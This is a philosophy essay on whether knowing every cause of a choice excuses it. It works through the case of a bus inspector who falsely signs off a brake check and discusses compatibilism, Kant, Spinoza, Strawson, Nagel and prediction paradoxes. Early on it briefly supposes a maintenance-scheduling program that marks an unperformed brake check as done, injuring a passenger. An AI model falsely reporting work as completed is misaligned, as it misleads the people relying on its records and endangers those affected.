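# Moral responsibility when every cause of a choice is known

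## The question and its terms

A person is morally responsible for an act when it is fitting for others to praise or blame them for it. Philosophers have long asked whether anyone can be morally responsible if earlier events caused their choices. A narrower question is whether it makes any difference to blame if someone also knows all those causes.

Suppose Dana, who inspects buses at a depot, signs off a brake check one evening that she never made. The next day the brakes fail and a passenger is injured. Dana later obtains a complete and accurate record of every event that helped cause her choice, going back to before she was born. It shows that the depot was short of staff, that she had slept badly, and that her last forty checks had found no faults. It also covers her schooling, her temperament and the household she grew up in. The question is whether she still deserves blame.

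Dana has a counterpart in software. At another depot, a program that schedules maintenance and releases vehicles for service marks a brake check as done although nobody did one, and a passenger suffers the same injury. The program is a machine agent, a software system that pursues goals by choosing and carrying out actions. Its engineers logged every step that led to the false entry. Such a log normally starts when the program starts, but this one also covers how people designed and built the program, as a complete record must. Few people doubt that an inspector is ordinarily open to blame, so Dana's case isolates the effect of the record. The program's case raises a further doubt about whether anyone could sensibly blame a program at all.

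### What blame requires

A worn brake pad is responsible for an accident if it caused the accident, while an inspector is responsible for the brakes because checking them is her job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes both senses from moral responsibility, which concerns whether a person's relation to her act makes it appropriate for others to hold her accountable for it.

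The moral sense of responsibility has stronger and weaker forms. In the strongest, which philosophers call basic desert, Dana deserves blame simply because she knowingly did wrong, even if blaming her would teach her nothing and deter nobody. Waller (2019), in *Free Will*, a review of recent research, describes this kind of responsibility as backward-looking, meaning that the response has to fit what the agent did and her state of mind when she did it. Forward-looking responsibility depends on effects, such as whether blaming Dana will make her or her colleagues more careful. Most of the dispute about causes concerns basic desert, and "moral responsibility" without qualification means responsibility in that sense.

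Answerability is weaker. Dana is answerable if the passenger may demand that she give and defend her reasons for signing. One can accept that she is answerable and still deny that she deserves to suffer for what she did. A complete record of causes also helps less in meeting this demand than it may seem, because most of the causes it lists are not reasons. Her bad night contributed to her signing, but she did not treat it as a reason to sign. The passenger wants to know what she thought justified the false entry, if anything.

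According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually name two conditions an agent must meet for blame to fit, each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition requires an adequate degree of control or freedom in acting. Waller illustrates it with a woman who knocks an elderly pedestrian to the ground. Blaming her makes sense if she barged through the crowd to avoid missing the start of a play, but not if an unexpected seizure threw her into him. Many philosophers add that an agent has the required control only if she could have done otherwise. The knowledge condition requires that she had a sufficient grasp of what she was doing and what might come of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* describe the separation of the two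 conditions as orthodoxy, though some philosophers, including Alfred Mele and Neil Levy, count knowledge as part of control.

The knowledge condition requires Dana to have known what she was doing when she signed the form. She knew that evening that she had not looked at the brakes, that the form said she had, and that people would ride on that bus. She therefore met the condition, even though she had very little idea why she was the sort of inspector who would sign anyway. Learning the causes of her act later, from the record, does not change what she knew then. So if the record gives her an excuse, it must do so by revealing some lack of control.

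### Determinism and transparency

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. Waller illustrates it with a scenario from an experiment by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, in which a universe starts over and over from exactly the same conditions, under the same laws. If determinism is true of that universe, a woman named Jill who steals a necklace the first time steals it at the same moment every time, and Dana, in such a universe, would also sign every time.

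Determinism rules out a different choice by Dana only if the laws of nature and the entire past stay the same, down to her mood and the number of hours she slept. It does not imply that she would have signed no matter what. If a colleague had mentioned an odd noise from that bus, she might well have gone out to look.

A choice is causally transparent when a complete record of its causes is available to the agent, to others or to both. Causal transparency and determinism can each hold without the other, because transparency depends on what somebody knows, while determinism concerns how the world works regardless of what anyone knows.

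If determinism is true, earlier events fixed every choice anyone has ever made, but hardly any of those choices are transparent. For example, a farmer's choice a thousand years ago to plough one field before another would have been determined, but it is opaque because nobody has, or will have, a complete record of its causes.

The opposite combination, in which every cause is known but the causes don't determine the choice, is less familiar. Suppose that the staff shortage, the bad night and everything else in Dana's past left a 70 per cent chance that she would sign and a 30 per cent chance that she would walk out to the bus, and that nothing in the world settled which. A record could still list every cause and what each contributed to the 70 per cent. Yet nobody could deduce from that record that she would sign, or learn from it why she signed rather than checked. Some philosophers, whom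 Waller calls event-causalists, believe that human decisions are like this. They hold that beliefs, desires and intentions cause our free decisions without making them inevitable. So anyone who infers "it had to happen" from "I can see every cause" is also assuming that the causes left only one outcome open.

The phrase "can trace every cause" also leaves open who traces the causes, and when. Dana might know them before choosing whether to sign. Her knowledge would then be another influence on the choice, and she might refuse to sign because of it, though it is doubtful that any agent could have a complete forecast of a choice she is still making. She might know the causes only afterwards, as in the example. In that case the record played no part in what she did and can only change how she and other people judge it. Or others might know the causes while she does not. The engineers can read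 the program's log whether or not the program has access to it, and an investigator could compile Dana's record and never show it to her. If the investigator had the record in time to stop her, he may bear some responsibility himself, but that does not change how much control Dana had.

### Three positions on determinism

Philosophers have argued about determinism far longer than about transparency. They usually argue in terms of free will, by which most of them mean the control that responsibility requires. Their answers fall into three main groups. Waller sorts them by whether free will could exist in a deterministic world and whether any actual person has it, two questions that people often confuse.

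Compatibilism is the view that an agent can be morally responsible even if determinism is true. Compatibilists need not believe that determinism is true. In an old version of the view, associated with Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, an act is free if it comes from the agent's own desires and intentions rather than from a threat or a compulsion. Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, requires somewhat more: the agent must act on beliefs and desires, have different courses of action to choose from, and have mental states that make the difference to what she does. He defines the second condition in a way he considers consistent with determinism. He points out that nobody could have free will if it required control over one's entire causal past, and that courts do not require such control when they distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. List applies the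 same three conditions to machines, so having a deterministic or predictable algorithm does not by itself disqualify the scheduling program. A compatibilist reading Dana's record would look for particular entries, such as a threat or a seizure, and would not excuse her just because the record is complete.

Libertarianism combines incompatibilism, the claim that nobody is responsible if determinism is true, with the claim that some choices are undetermined and free. It is unrelated to the political doctrine of the same name. The argument for incompatibilism is that neither the distant past nor the laws of nature are up to Dana, and if together they fix her signature, it is hard to see how the signature could be up to her. Libertarians therefore require that more than one option was open to her given everything exactly as it was. They can accept that her choice had causes and that she has a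 record of them all, as long as those causes did not determine it. Their critics reply that an undetermined choice looks like a matter of luck, because if the same Dana with the same thoughts might equally have gone out to the bus, it is hard to see what she contributed to the difference.

Free-will scepticism is the view that nobody has the freedom that basic desert requires, whether or not determinism is true. Derk Pereboom, one of its best-known defenders, argues that people lack this freedom if factors beyond their control determine their acts, and equally if their acts come about by chance. He allows that people would have it if they had a special power, as persons, to cause things without anything determining them to do so, but he thinks it unlikely that they do. For a sceptic, Dana's record only fills in the details of a history that she was bound to have in some form. The depot may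 still respond to what she did, since Pereboom accepts forward-looking blame, which aims to improve character, repair relationships and protect other people.

Most academic philosophers who answered the largest survey of their profession favour compatibilism. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) found that 59.2 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned toward it, against 18.8 per cent for libertarianism and 11.2 per cent for the view that there is no free will. Most of the others were undecided, held an alternative view or objected to the question. The online results page, PhilPapers' *Free will*, lists 1,758 answers to this question and shows that support for compatibilism in a similar group of departments rose from 59.1 per cent in 2009 to 62.8 per cent in 2020. Only 23 per cent of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and the invitations went largely to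 people who work or publish in English. The question asked about free will without mentioning basic desert, so some of the 59 per cent may have had a weaker kind of responsibility in mind. Bourget and Chalmers decline to treat the figures as evidence of which view is true.

### Spinoza and Kant on knowing the causes

The survey did not ask about transparency. Two classical philosophers came closer to it, and they disagreed.

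The seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza thought that people believe they are free because they are ignorant of causes. In a letter he asks his reader to imagine a stone that has been set in motion and becomes able to think while it flies. Aware only of its own effort to keep moving, the stone would believe that it was completely free and that it flew on because it wished to. Spinoza thought the freedom people commonly boast of is the same mistake, since they are conscious of their desires but ignorant of what determined them. His examples are a baby who wants milk, an angry child who wants revenge and a drunk who says things he will later regret.

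This is incomplete as an argument against freedom. It explains why people would believe they were free even if they were not, but a belief with a poor origin can still be true. Spinoza has other arguments for his claim that every act of will has a determining cause, which itself has a cause. But if he is right about where the belief in freedom comes from, Dana, unlike most people, no longer has the ignorance that supported it. Her sense of having been free might still survive. Spinoza compares the error to our impression that the sun is near, which persists after we learn its true distance.

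A friend of Spinoza's correspondent objected that, if people act from necessity, all wickedness is excusable. Spinoza answered that people who are wicked from necessity are no less harmful and no less to be feared. That is a reason to guard against Dana, but it doesn't address whether she deserves anything.

Just over a century later, Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason*, accepted nearly everything Spinoza had said about causes but rejected his conclusion. Kant wrote that if we knew all of a man's motives, even the smallest, and every outside circumstance that could affect them, we could calculate what the man would do "with as great certainty as a lunar or solar eclipse" and still maintain that he was free. Pereboom (2026), in *Kant on Free Will*, quotes a parallel passage from the earlier *Critique of Pure Reason*, in which Kant says that if we investigated fully enough,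 we could predict every human action and recognise it as necessary.

Kant describes someone much like Dana. The man has done wrong and can explain the act as the natural result of bad habits that grew on him through inattention, but he still reproaches himself. The example does not fully suit Kant's argument, because a reader may blame the man for having let the habits grow. A few lines later, Kant turns to the harder case of people who are vicious from childhood despite an education that did others good. He says that we blame them too, and that they accept the blame.

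Kant was still not a compatibilist in the usual sense. He called it a "wretched subterfuge" to say that an act is free because its causes lie inside the agent, since a clock also moves its own hands and a roasting spit turns by itself once wound up. Even if the inner causes are thoughts, he argued, the act is not free if those thoughts were produced by earlier conditions no longer in the agent's power. Pereboom reads him the same way. Kant's solution is that causal necessity governs a person only as she appears in time. As she is in herself, she stands outside time, nothing precedes her will, and the whole observable course of her character is her own doing. He conceded that this could hardly be put clearly, and asked whether anyone had a better answer.

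Kant and Spinoza, then, agree on what full knowledge of causes would reveal but disagree about whether there is anything else to a person. Kant thinks there is, and that it exists outside time. Because it is not an event, even a complete record of Dana's choice could not contain it or provide evidence against it, and no investigator could check whether it was there. Someone who wants to go on blaming Dana without accepting this part of Kant's view has to find the grounds in the record, in what moved her to sign and how she would have responded to a reason not to.

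## Whether explaining a choice excuses it

According to an old French proverb, to understand all is to forgive all. Ward Jones, in *Explanation and Condemnation*, accepts that the way we explain someone's behaviour affects how we judge her for it, but he asks which kinds of explanation have this effect, and why. Dana's record is an extreme test of the proverb, since it leaves no cause out. Forgiving her would not settle whether she deserves blame, though. People often forgive wrongs that had no excuse, and someone with a full excuse has done nothing that needs forgiving. To bear on blame, the proverb has to become an argument that Dana has an excuse:

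1. Dana's choice has a complete causal explanation.
2. Anyone who acts from causes outside their control has an excuse.
3. A complete causal explanation always reaches causes outside the agent's control.
4. So Dana has an excuse.

The example supplies premise 1, which would be true even if nobody had compiled the record. So if the argument works, it also excuses every inspector whose choices nobody has looked into, and the record only makes the argument more vivid. The argument doesn't depend on determinism either, since Dana would also have had no control over chance.

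Premise 3 is true as well, because a complete record includes events from before Dana was born, which she could not control. But the record also includes later causes. Dana remembered that forty checks had found no fault, judged that the brakes were probably fine and decided to sign. Those causes were not outside her control in the way her schooling was. "Acts from causes outside their control" might mean that some of the causes were outside the agent's control, which is true of every act, or that all of them were, which premise 3 does not establish.

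A defender of the argument could reply that Dana's judgement and decision were also outside her control, because they grew out of earlier events she did not control. This adds the claim that people control an act only if they also control whatever it came from. List, as the previous section mentioned, thinks this is a standard no one could meet. Whether or not he is right, even a complete explanation of Dana's choice could not show that the claim is true, because it is a claim about what control requires. The argument therefore depends on premise 2.

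### Causes and the accepted excuses

The American legal scholar Stephen Morse argues in *Causation, Compulsion, and Involuntariness* (1994) that premise 2 misdescribes the cases that make it sound right, such as the seizure that throws a woman into a pedestrian. He calls the belief that behaviour is excusable because it has causes the fundamental conceptual error of forensic psychiatry and, in other work, the fundamental psycholegal error.

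He thinks the error comes partly from people confusing causation with compulsion. He describes a writer who switches on her desk lamp because it is getting dark and later eats because she is hungry. Both acts have obvious causes, one outside her body and one inside it, but nothing compelled her, since she could have sat in the dark or gone without food until morning. The example separates causation from compulsion well enough, but it is less useful on blame because the writer has done nothing that needs an excuse.

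His other examples do involve wrongdoing. A terrorist plants a bomb out of political conviction, and another person plants one under the delusion that it will magically bring peace on earth. Both acts have causes and neither bomber is under compulsion. We hold the terrorist responsible but might excuse the deluded bomber because she is irrational. Similarly, the criminal law does not excuse a man whose brain tumour influenced his behaviour if he acted rationally and with the intention that the crime requires. It does excuse someone who is incapable of rationality through no fault of his own, even if doctors can find nothing wrong with his brain. Children escape liability because they are not yet fully rational, not because their behaviour has more causes than an adult's. An unusual brain scan in Dana's record would therefore not excuse her by itself. We would have to know how the abnormality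 affected her ability to think about what she was signing.

The main accepted excuses are ignorance, compulsion and incapacity, and small changes to Dana's story could give her each one. If a mechanic had given her a convincing but forged sheet of brake measurements, she would have signed in ignorance. If someone had threatened to kill her son unless she signed, she would have acted under compulsion. Morse counts cases where a physical force moves someone's body as compulsion, and also choices like this one, because they leave no reasonable alternative. If she had had a delusion about the bus, she might have been incapable of weighing the reasons for and against signing.

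The staff shortage also put Dana under pressure, but nowhere near enough to excuse the choice. The legal philosopher Michael Moore notes that the common law accepts duress as an excuse only if the threat was of death or serious injury, and never for killing. He also cites J. L. Austin's remark that it takes more to excuse stepping on a baby than stepping on a snail. How much pressure excuses an act depends on how bad the act is. This would be hard to understand if causes excused acts, since grave wrongs have causes just as trivial ones do.

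Each of these excuses changes what the false entry implies about Dana. If the sheet was forged or she was threatened, she might have signed it while caring about the passengers as much as she should. If she was deluded, she could not give their safety its proper weight. Learning that her signature had causes does not change what the entry implies about her, because the signature had causes in all three variations and in the original story. Morse makes the general point that if all behaviour has causes, having causes cannot distinguish the people we excuse from the people we don't.

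Someone could try to keep the distinction by claiming that only some behaviour is fully caused. The criminologist Sheldon Glueck, whom Moore cites, gave an average adult a "free-choosing capacity" of 50 to 65 per cent and a psychopath 30 to 45 per cent. Morse calls this kind of view wildly implausible as metaphysics. It would not help with Dana anyway, because we are assuming that Dana's record has no gaps.

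Morse's most important objection to premise 2 is that it would excuse everyone for everything, so nobody should ever be praised or blamed, which he considers absurd. But a free-will sceptic such as Pereboom already accepts that nobody deserves blame in the basic sense, and will not give up a premise because it implies this. Morse has shown that causation is not compulsion and is not among the excuses that people accept. A sceptic can agree with both points and still think that people ought to accept causation as an excuse.

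### Moore's criticism

Moore is a compatibilist who agrees with Morse that it is an error to think explaining a choice excuses it, but he finds Morse's defence incomplete. Morse argues from inside the law, often pointing out that no legal rule about criminal intent or excuses requires a court to decide whether the defendant's will was free. A critic outside the law can accept this and answer that the law rests on a mistake, as Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen have done in reply to Morse.

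The critic can even start from excuses that the law accepts, which Moore calls the beach-head argument. Asked why the Dana who signs because of the threat to her son is excused, most people would say that she had no real choice, or that she could not have done otherwise. The critic then points out that, if determinism is true, nobody could ever have done otherwise, so everyone has her excuse. Replying that determinism is not on the list of accepted excuses does not answer the critic, whose claim is about why those excuses are accepted.

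To answer the critic, we need a theory of "could have done otherwise" on which Dana could have done otherwise in the original story, even if her choice was determined, but not under the threat. This is the worked-out compatibilism that Moore finds missing. Morse prefers to avoid the subject. He considers the philosophical disputes about it endless, and he argues that most supposed compulsion is really irrationality. In a later chapter, *Internal and External Challenges to Culpability*, he maintains that one can consistently believe in a wholly physical universe and keep the traditional idea of responsibility. But that is a compatibilist thesis, and it cannot be established by inspecting legal rules.

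Moore also thinks the theory has to be compatibilist, because only a compatibilist denies premise 2, the idea that our choices would be excusable if earlier events determined them. Libertarianism doesn't challenge that premise, and neither does fictionalism, the proposal that courts should treat people as if they were free whether or not they are.

### Strawson on resentment

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson hoped to show that blame needs no such theory behind it. In his lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he said he did not know exactly what the thesis of determinism was, but argued that he could settle its bearing on blame without knowing. Those he called optimists defend blame and punishment as useful ways to regulate behaviour. Pessimists reply that this defence leaves out what matters, whether the offender deserves blame, and they think no one can deserve it if determinism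 is true. Strawson agreed that the optimists leave something out, but he thought it was a set of ordinary human feelings.

Strawson observed that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he does it out of contempt, but only in the second case will I feel much resentment. Resentment responds to the attitude towards us shown by another person's behaviour. Strawson called feelings like this reactive attitudes, and included gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings among them. We have corresponding feelings on behalf of other people and about ourselves. The injured passenger resents what Dana did, a stranger who reads about it is indignant, and Dana feels guilty. All of these feelings rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill.

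Strawson contrasted reactive attitudes, such as resentment, with the objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. Anyone who takes this attitude may fear, pity or even in some ways love the other person, but cannot resent her, and can only pretend to quarrel or reason with her.

On this account, excuses work in one of two ways. Some, such as "she didn't know" or "she was pushed", show that the injury did not come from a lack of goodwill. She is still a fully responsible person, but she is not to blame for this injury. Others, such as "she's only a child" or a plea of severe mental illness, suggest that we should not make the usual demand for goodwill of her at all, and they move us towards the objective attitude. Philosophers now call only the first kind "excuses" and call the second kind "exemptions".

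Strawson asked whether determinism could make either sort of plea true of everyone. It does not imply that everyone who causes an injury was ignorant or had no choice. He said that would result from universal goodwill, not from determinism. Nor could determinism imply that everyone is abnormal, since abnormality cannot be universal. He added that when we take the objective attitude to a disturbed person, we don't do so because we think her behaviour was determined in some sense that might apply to all behaviour. Nobody thinks that growing up is a gradual change from determined to undetermined behaviour.

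Someone may still ask whether it would be rational to give up resentment altogether if determinism were true. Strawson replied that resentment and the other reactive attitudes are so deep a part of human relationships that we could not give them up because of a theory. He added that if we did have the choice, we should base it on what human life would gain or lose, and he thought determinism had no bearing on that.

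The weak point is the claim about abnormality. Most people cannot be abnormal, but everyone could lack some capacity that responsibility requires, just as no one can remember being born. The appeal to human nature also has a gap. Even if we cannot stop resenting one another, it does not follow that anyone deserves resentment. In Spinoza's example, the sun goes on looking near even when we know it is far away. Paul Russell makes the related objection that having such feelings at all may need no justification, but each particular instance of resentment can still be inappropriate, and determinism might make every instance so.

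De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path*, recounts an objection that the Indian philosopher Rajendra Prasad raised against Strawson in 1995. Prasad argued that determinism might make resentment inappropriate directly, without first making anyone ignorant, disturbed or childish. To rule this out, Strawson would have to assume that only the pleas on his list can make resentment inappropriate, which is the point in dispute. Strawson accepted the objection and conceded that his argument was "either invalid or question-begging".

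He then gave the kind of answer that Moore demands from Morse. He agreed that we rightly blame someone only if she could have acted otherwise. He meant that she was not under overwhelming compulsion, had the means and opportunity to do something else, and ideally knew what she was doing and chose it in the light of her beliefs and values. He saw no conflict between these conditions and every event having a cause, and he was content if that made him a mere compatibilist. De Mesel argues that this later position is consistent with the lecture, in which the reactive attitudes explain why people have a concept of responsibility at all. Even so, the case against determinism as an excuse now depends on these conditions, and an incompatibilist will dispute their account of "could have acted otherwise".

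The lecture still helps explain how a complete record affects its readers. Strawson noticed that we can take the objective attitude even to normal adults, for a while, as a relief from the strains of involvement, as an aid to policy or out of curiosity. A passenger who reads hundreds of pages on Dana's childhood, her sleep and her staffing rota may well start to see her as a mechanism that went wrong. But he could have come to see her that way without the record, if he had grown tired of being angry, so the change in his attitude is not evidence that his resentment was a mistake.

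### Nagel on moral luck

Thomas Nagel thinks the change goes deeper than a change of mood. His essay *Moral Luck* (1979) begins with the idea that people are not to blame for what they cannot control, then shows that much of what we blame them for is outside their control. One of his examples is close to Dana's case. A lorry driver has not had his brakes checked, and a child runs into the road. If the child dies, the driver will blame himself for the death. If no child had appeared, he would have had only minor negligence to regret, although he had no control over whether one did. An inspector who made a false entry like Dana's, for a bus whose brakes happened to hold, was lucky in the same way.

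This is luck in how things turn out. Nagel describes three other kinds: luck in the circumstances a person faces, in her temperament and abilities, and in how earlier events determine her choices. Dana chose neither the depot's staff shortage nor her own temperament. Judging only the act of will with which she decided to sign would not remove luck, because that act also had causes outside her control. Nagel writes that under this scrutiny the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point".

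Nagel anticipates the reply that premise 2 generalises too broadly from cases like seizures. He thinks that when we consider each further way in which someone lacked control, we find that it weakens the judgement by itself, without our applying a general rule. He also considers the compatibilist answer that Dana is responsible for what she actually did, even though she would have acted differently with a different history. His only objection is that this answer fails to explain why the doubt arises. His own explanation is that we judge a person, but once we see her acts as events among other events, there no longer seems to be a person to judge.

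Dana need not have vanished from the situation just because she is hard to find in a long list of causes. The record includes her noticing, judging and deciding, and these don't become things that merely happened to her when we list what led up to them. Nagel compares responsibility with knowledge, since our beliefs also have causes we don't control. Most people respond by asking whether a belief came about in a way that tends to lead to the truth, rather than concluding that nobody knows anything. A compatibilist can similarly ask whether Dana's choice came about in a way that was sensitive to reasons. Nagel finds both answers incomplete. He offers no solution, and he doubts that indeterminism would help, since an uncaused act also looks like something that just happens. His essay supports the claim that the doubt is natural more than it supports premise 2.

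### The history of Robert Harris

The pull that Nagel describes is especially hard to resist in a real case that Gary Watson discusses in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987). In California in 1978, Robert Harris and his brother took a car from two teenage boys to use in a bank robbery. Harris shot both boys dead, laughed about it afterwards and ate a hamburger they had bought. Most people who read this feel horror and anger. Then they learn that Harris's father beat him savagely as a child, that his mother came to reject him and that he entered youth detention at fourteen. Many then feel pity for the child he was, which interferes with their anger at him but doesn't replace it.

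Harris's history isn't an ordinary excuse, because he knew what he was doing and nobody forced him to do it. Nor is he obviously exempt, as a child or a deluded person would be. Strawson listed unfortunate formative circumstances among the things that move us towards the objective attitude, but he did not explain why they should. Watson suggests that blame is partly a form of communication, which makes sense only if the other person can understand the moral demand behind it. This explains why small children are exempt. It also implies that someone evil enough may be beyond the reach of moral demands, in which case the worst people would be exempt because of their evil. Wallace (2019) takes up this awkward consequence in *Responsibility and the Limits of Good and Evil*.

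Harris's history also makes us think that we might have turned out like him if we had grown up as he did. That is a reason for humility, and perhaps for doubting whether we are the right people to condemn him, but it doesn't settle whether he deserves condemnation.

Harris's history moves readers because of the cruelty in it, not because it explains what he did. Suppose another murderer had a kind and comfortable childhood but did exactly what Harris did, and an investigator compiled a complete record of the causes. His acts would be explained just as fully, but few readers would feel the same pity. Part of the pity for Harris is sorrow for a child whom adults treated cruelly, which is compatible with blaming the man. Another part may be a suspicion that the cruelty destroyed his ability to care about other people or to see why he should. If it did, he may have been exempt from blame before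 anyone looked into his childhood, and the record would be how we found out.

The same is true of Dana. If her record showed that her bad nights were the first sign of an illness that was already damaging her judgement, she had at least a partial excuse on the evening she signed, even though nobody knew about the illness yet. If the record contains nothing like that, the only excuse left is that her choice had causes. Whether that excuses her depends on whether responsibility requires that she could have chosen otherwise with the same past, whether it was enough that she could respond to reasons, and whether she had to be in some deeper way the source of what she did.

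## Whether an agent can know all the causes of its own choice

Dana obtained her record after she had signed. Anyone writing it the evening before would have had to forecast the last causes of her choice, which were thoughts she had not yet had. Reading the forecast could have affected her decision, so it isn't obvious that the forecast could be accurate, or that she could believe it and still make up her mind. If she could, she would also have been warned, which bears on how much blame she deserves.

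### Forecasts that the agent sees

A hypothetical contrarian agent does the opposite of whatever forecast it sees. If 1 stands for acting and 0 for not acting, the agent's response to seeing a forecast p is f(p) = 1 − p. It doesn't act if the forecast is 1, and it acts if the forecast is 0. An accurate forecast would need f(p) = p, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. So even a forecaster who knows everything about this agent, including that it is contrarian, can't show it an accurate forecast.

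An agent that either acts or doesn't can respond to the two forecasts in four ways:

| Agent | Told it will act | Told it won't act | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set on acting | Acts | Acts | "It will act" |
| Set on not acting | Doesn't act | Doesn't act | "It won't act" |
| Suggestible | Acts | Doesn't act | Both |
| Contrarian | Doesn't act | Acts | Neither |

*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) describes a device with a red bulb, a green bulb and a button of each colour. Pressing the green button lights the red bulb, and pressing the red button lights the green one. Anyone who has to predict which bulb will light by pressing the button of that colour will be wrong every time, even if they understand the wiring perfectly. Syrakos would like people to have libertarian free will, but he concludes that the puzzle doesn't support it. The puzzle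 shows only that nobody can make a correct prediction while also acting to falsify it. Since a mindless device can defeat a prediction, Dana's ability to defeat one would not be evidence that she was free.

Most people respond to forecasts less rigidly than a contrarian does. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a forecast changes Dana's chance of signing according to f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p, where p is now the forecast chance. If the forecast is 0 per cent, she becomes complacent, and her real chance is 80 per cent. If it is 100 per cent, she is alarmed, and her real chance falls to 30 per cent. Both forecasts are badly wrong. But p = 0.8 − 0.5p has the solution p = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53, so a forecast of 53 per cent will be right after she has responded to it. Any response that varies smoothly with the forecast has at least one such solution. The response cannot be lower than the forecast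 at p = 0 or higher than it at p = 1, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

If an agent's response to a forecast changes abruptly at some point, there may be no forecast that matches the response. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* imagines a rebel called Bob and a machine that predicts what he will do with 99 per cent accuracy, as long as he doesn't see its predictions. When Bob does see one, he does the predicted act if the machine gives it a chance below 50 per cent, and refuses otherwise, so no forecast he sees is right. The post compares this with the halting problem in computer science, where no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof of that result also builds a predictor into the thing it is supposed to predict.

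### MacKay and Popper

The brain scientist Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that the difficulty isn't limited to rebels like Bob. He assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is completely deterministic and that any change in what a person believes involves some change in her brain. Suppose an observer writes a complete description of the state Dana's brain will be in a minute from now. If the description is accurate as long as she hasn't heard of it, it will become inaccurate if she believes it, because believing it changes her brain. The observer could instead describe the state her brain would be in if she believed the description. But that description would be accurate only if she believed it, so she wouldn't be mistaken if she didn't. No complete description would be accurate both if she believed it and if she didn't. MacKay concluded that until Dana chooses, her choice is logically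 indeterminate for her, even if an observer who keeps quiet can predict it perfectly.

Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, thinks MacKay has found only ordinary ignorance, because a good enough forecaster could allow for the effects of telling Dana and make a forecast that is true for her as well as for everyone else. He also recommends an earlier reply by the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, who read such forecasts as holding only if other things stay the same. On that reading, "Dana will sign if nobody tells her this" can be true for both the observer and Dana, and her hearing it does not make it false.

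MacKay's argument is also about a complete description of a brain, which people seldom need in order to know what they will do. If Dana is set on signing, reading the forecast will change the state of her brain, but she will sign whether or not she reads it. She could therefore know that she was going to sign without knowing every cause of it. MacKay's argument implies a limit on how much of her own record she could have in advance, but it leaves open whether she could know the choice recorded at the end.

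The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even a deterministic machine could not fully predict its own future. A machine that predicts itself has to include the effects of making the prediction. Working out those effects has further effects, which it must also include, and so on. Popper added that a machine that cannot predict itself also cannot predict how it will disturb the things around it. To predict other predicting machines, it would have to not interact with them.

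Fink suspects, though he admits this is only an intuition, that a powerful enough method could find a prediction that accounts for its own effects, as the equation for Dana did. That equation was far easier than Popper's task because it had to match only one number, while a machine that predicts itself completely has to represent every part of itself, including the part doing the representing. Syrakos and Takács agree with Popper that a physical system cannot predict itself perfectly. Takács reports that Popper drew on Kurt Gödel's work in logic, and concludes that scientific determinism contradicts itself.

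That last step does not follow, because determinism does not require that anyone can predict the future. Rummens and Cuypers use "embedded predictability" to mean that some being or computer within a universe could predict everything that will happen in it. A deterministic universe can lack embedded predictability, just as the device with two bulbs is deterministic even though nobody who has to announce a forecast by pressing its buttons can get it right.

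None of these arguments rules out an accurate forecast that nobody shows to the agent. The machine in the blog post remains 99 per cent accurate about Bob if the researchers keep its predictions from him. The arguments also don't rule out a complete record made after the choice, because Dana cannot defy a document about something she has already done, and reading it was not among the causes it has to list. They therefore don't affect Dana's original case or the case in which the investigator had the record and she did not. They cast doubt only on whether an agent can survey every cause of a choice before making it.

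### Deliberating about what earlier events have settled

Even without a forecast, Dana might believe in determinism, and so believe that earlier events had already settled whether she would sign. Some philosophers think this belief alone would make it irrational for her to deliberate. Peter van Inwagen imagined a person in a room with two doors who believes one is locked but has no idea which. He thought such a person could not deliberate about which door to leave by. A determinist seems to be in the same position whenever she makes a choice, since she believes that every option but one is closed.

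Pereboom, though a free-will sceptic, thinks that determinists can deliberate rationally. On his account, the agent must not be certain which option she will take, and as far as she can tell, each option must be consistent with everything else she treats as settled. She must also believe that her deliberation will be effective, meaning that if she judged one option best, she would under normal conditions take it for that reason. The person in the room cannot believe this, because deciding that the left-hand door is better won't unlock it. Dana can meet these conditions even if she is a determinist, because she doesn't know what earlier events have settled and can expect to walk out to the bus if she concludes that she should.

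Yishai Cohen, in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, offers a counterexample. Betty can press one button to receive $1,000 or another to give the money to Oxfam. She believes that neuroscientists have already tossed a coin to decide which button she will press. While she deliberates, they will briefly make her either more or less selfish so that she chooses the button the coin selected. They will not change her judgement about which button she has most reason to press. Betty doesn't know how the coin landed, and Cohen argues that she meets Pereboom's conditions. Yet he thinks she cannot rationally deliberate about which button to press.

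Cohen supports this verdict with a principle he calls Causal Influence. Suppose you believe that somebody else will do one of two things, that you cannot affect which, and that one would guarantee a certain event while the other would prevent it. Then you cannot rationally deliberate about whether to let the event happen. For example, Alex is watching a billiards match live on television. The next shot will pocket one ball if the player strikes to the left and another if he strikes to the right. It would make no sense for Alex to deliberate about which ball to let in. Cohen says Betty has no more influence over the coin than Alex has over the player.

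Cohen then varies what Betty believes. In the second case, she believes the neuroscientists programmed her at the beginning of her life. In the third, she believes her community's training practices determine her choice, and in the fourth, she believes only the past and the laws of nature do. He finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, and concludes that a person who believes in determinism cannot rationally deliberate.

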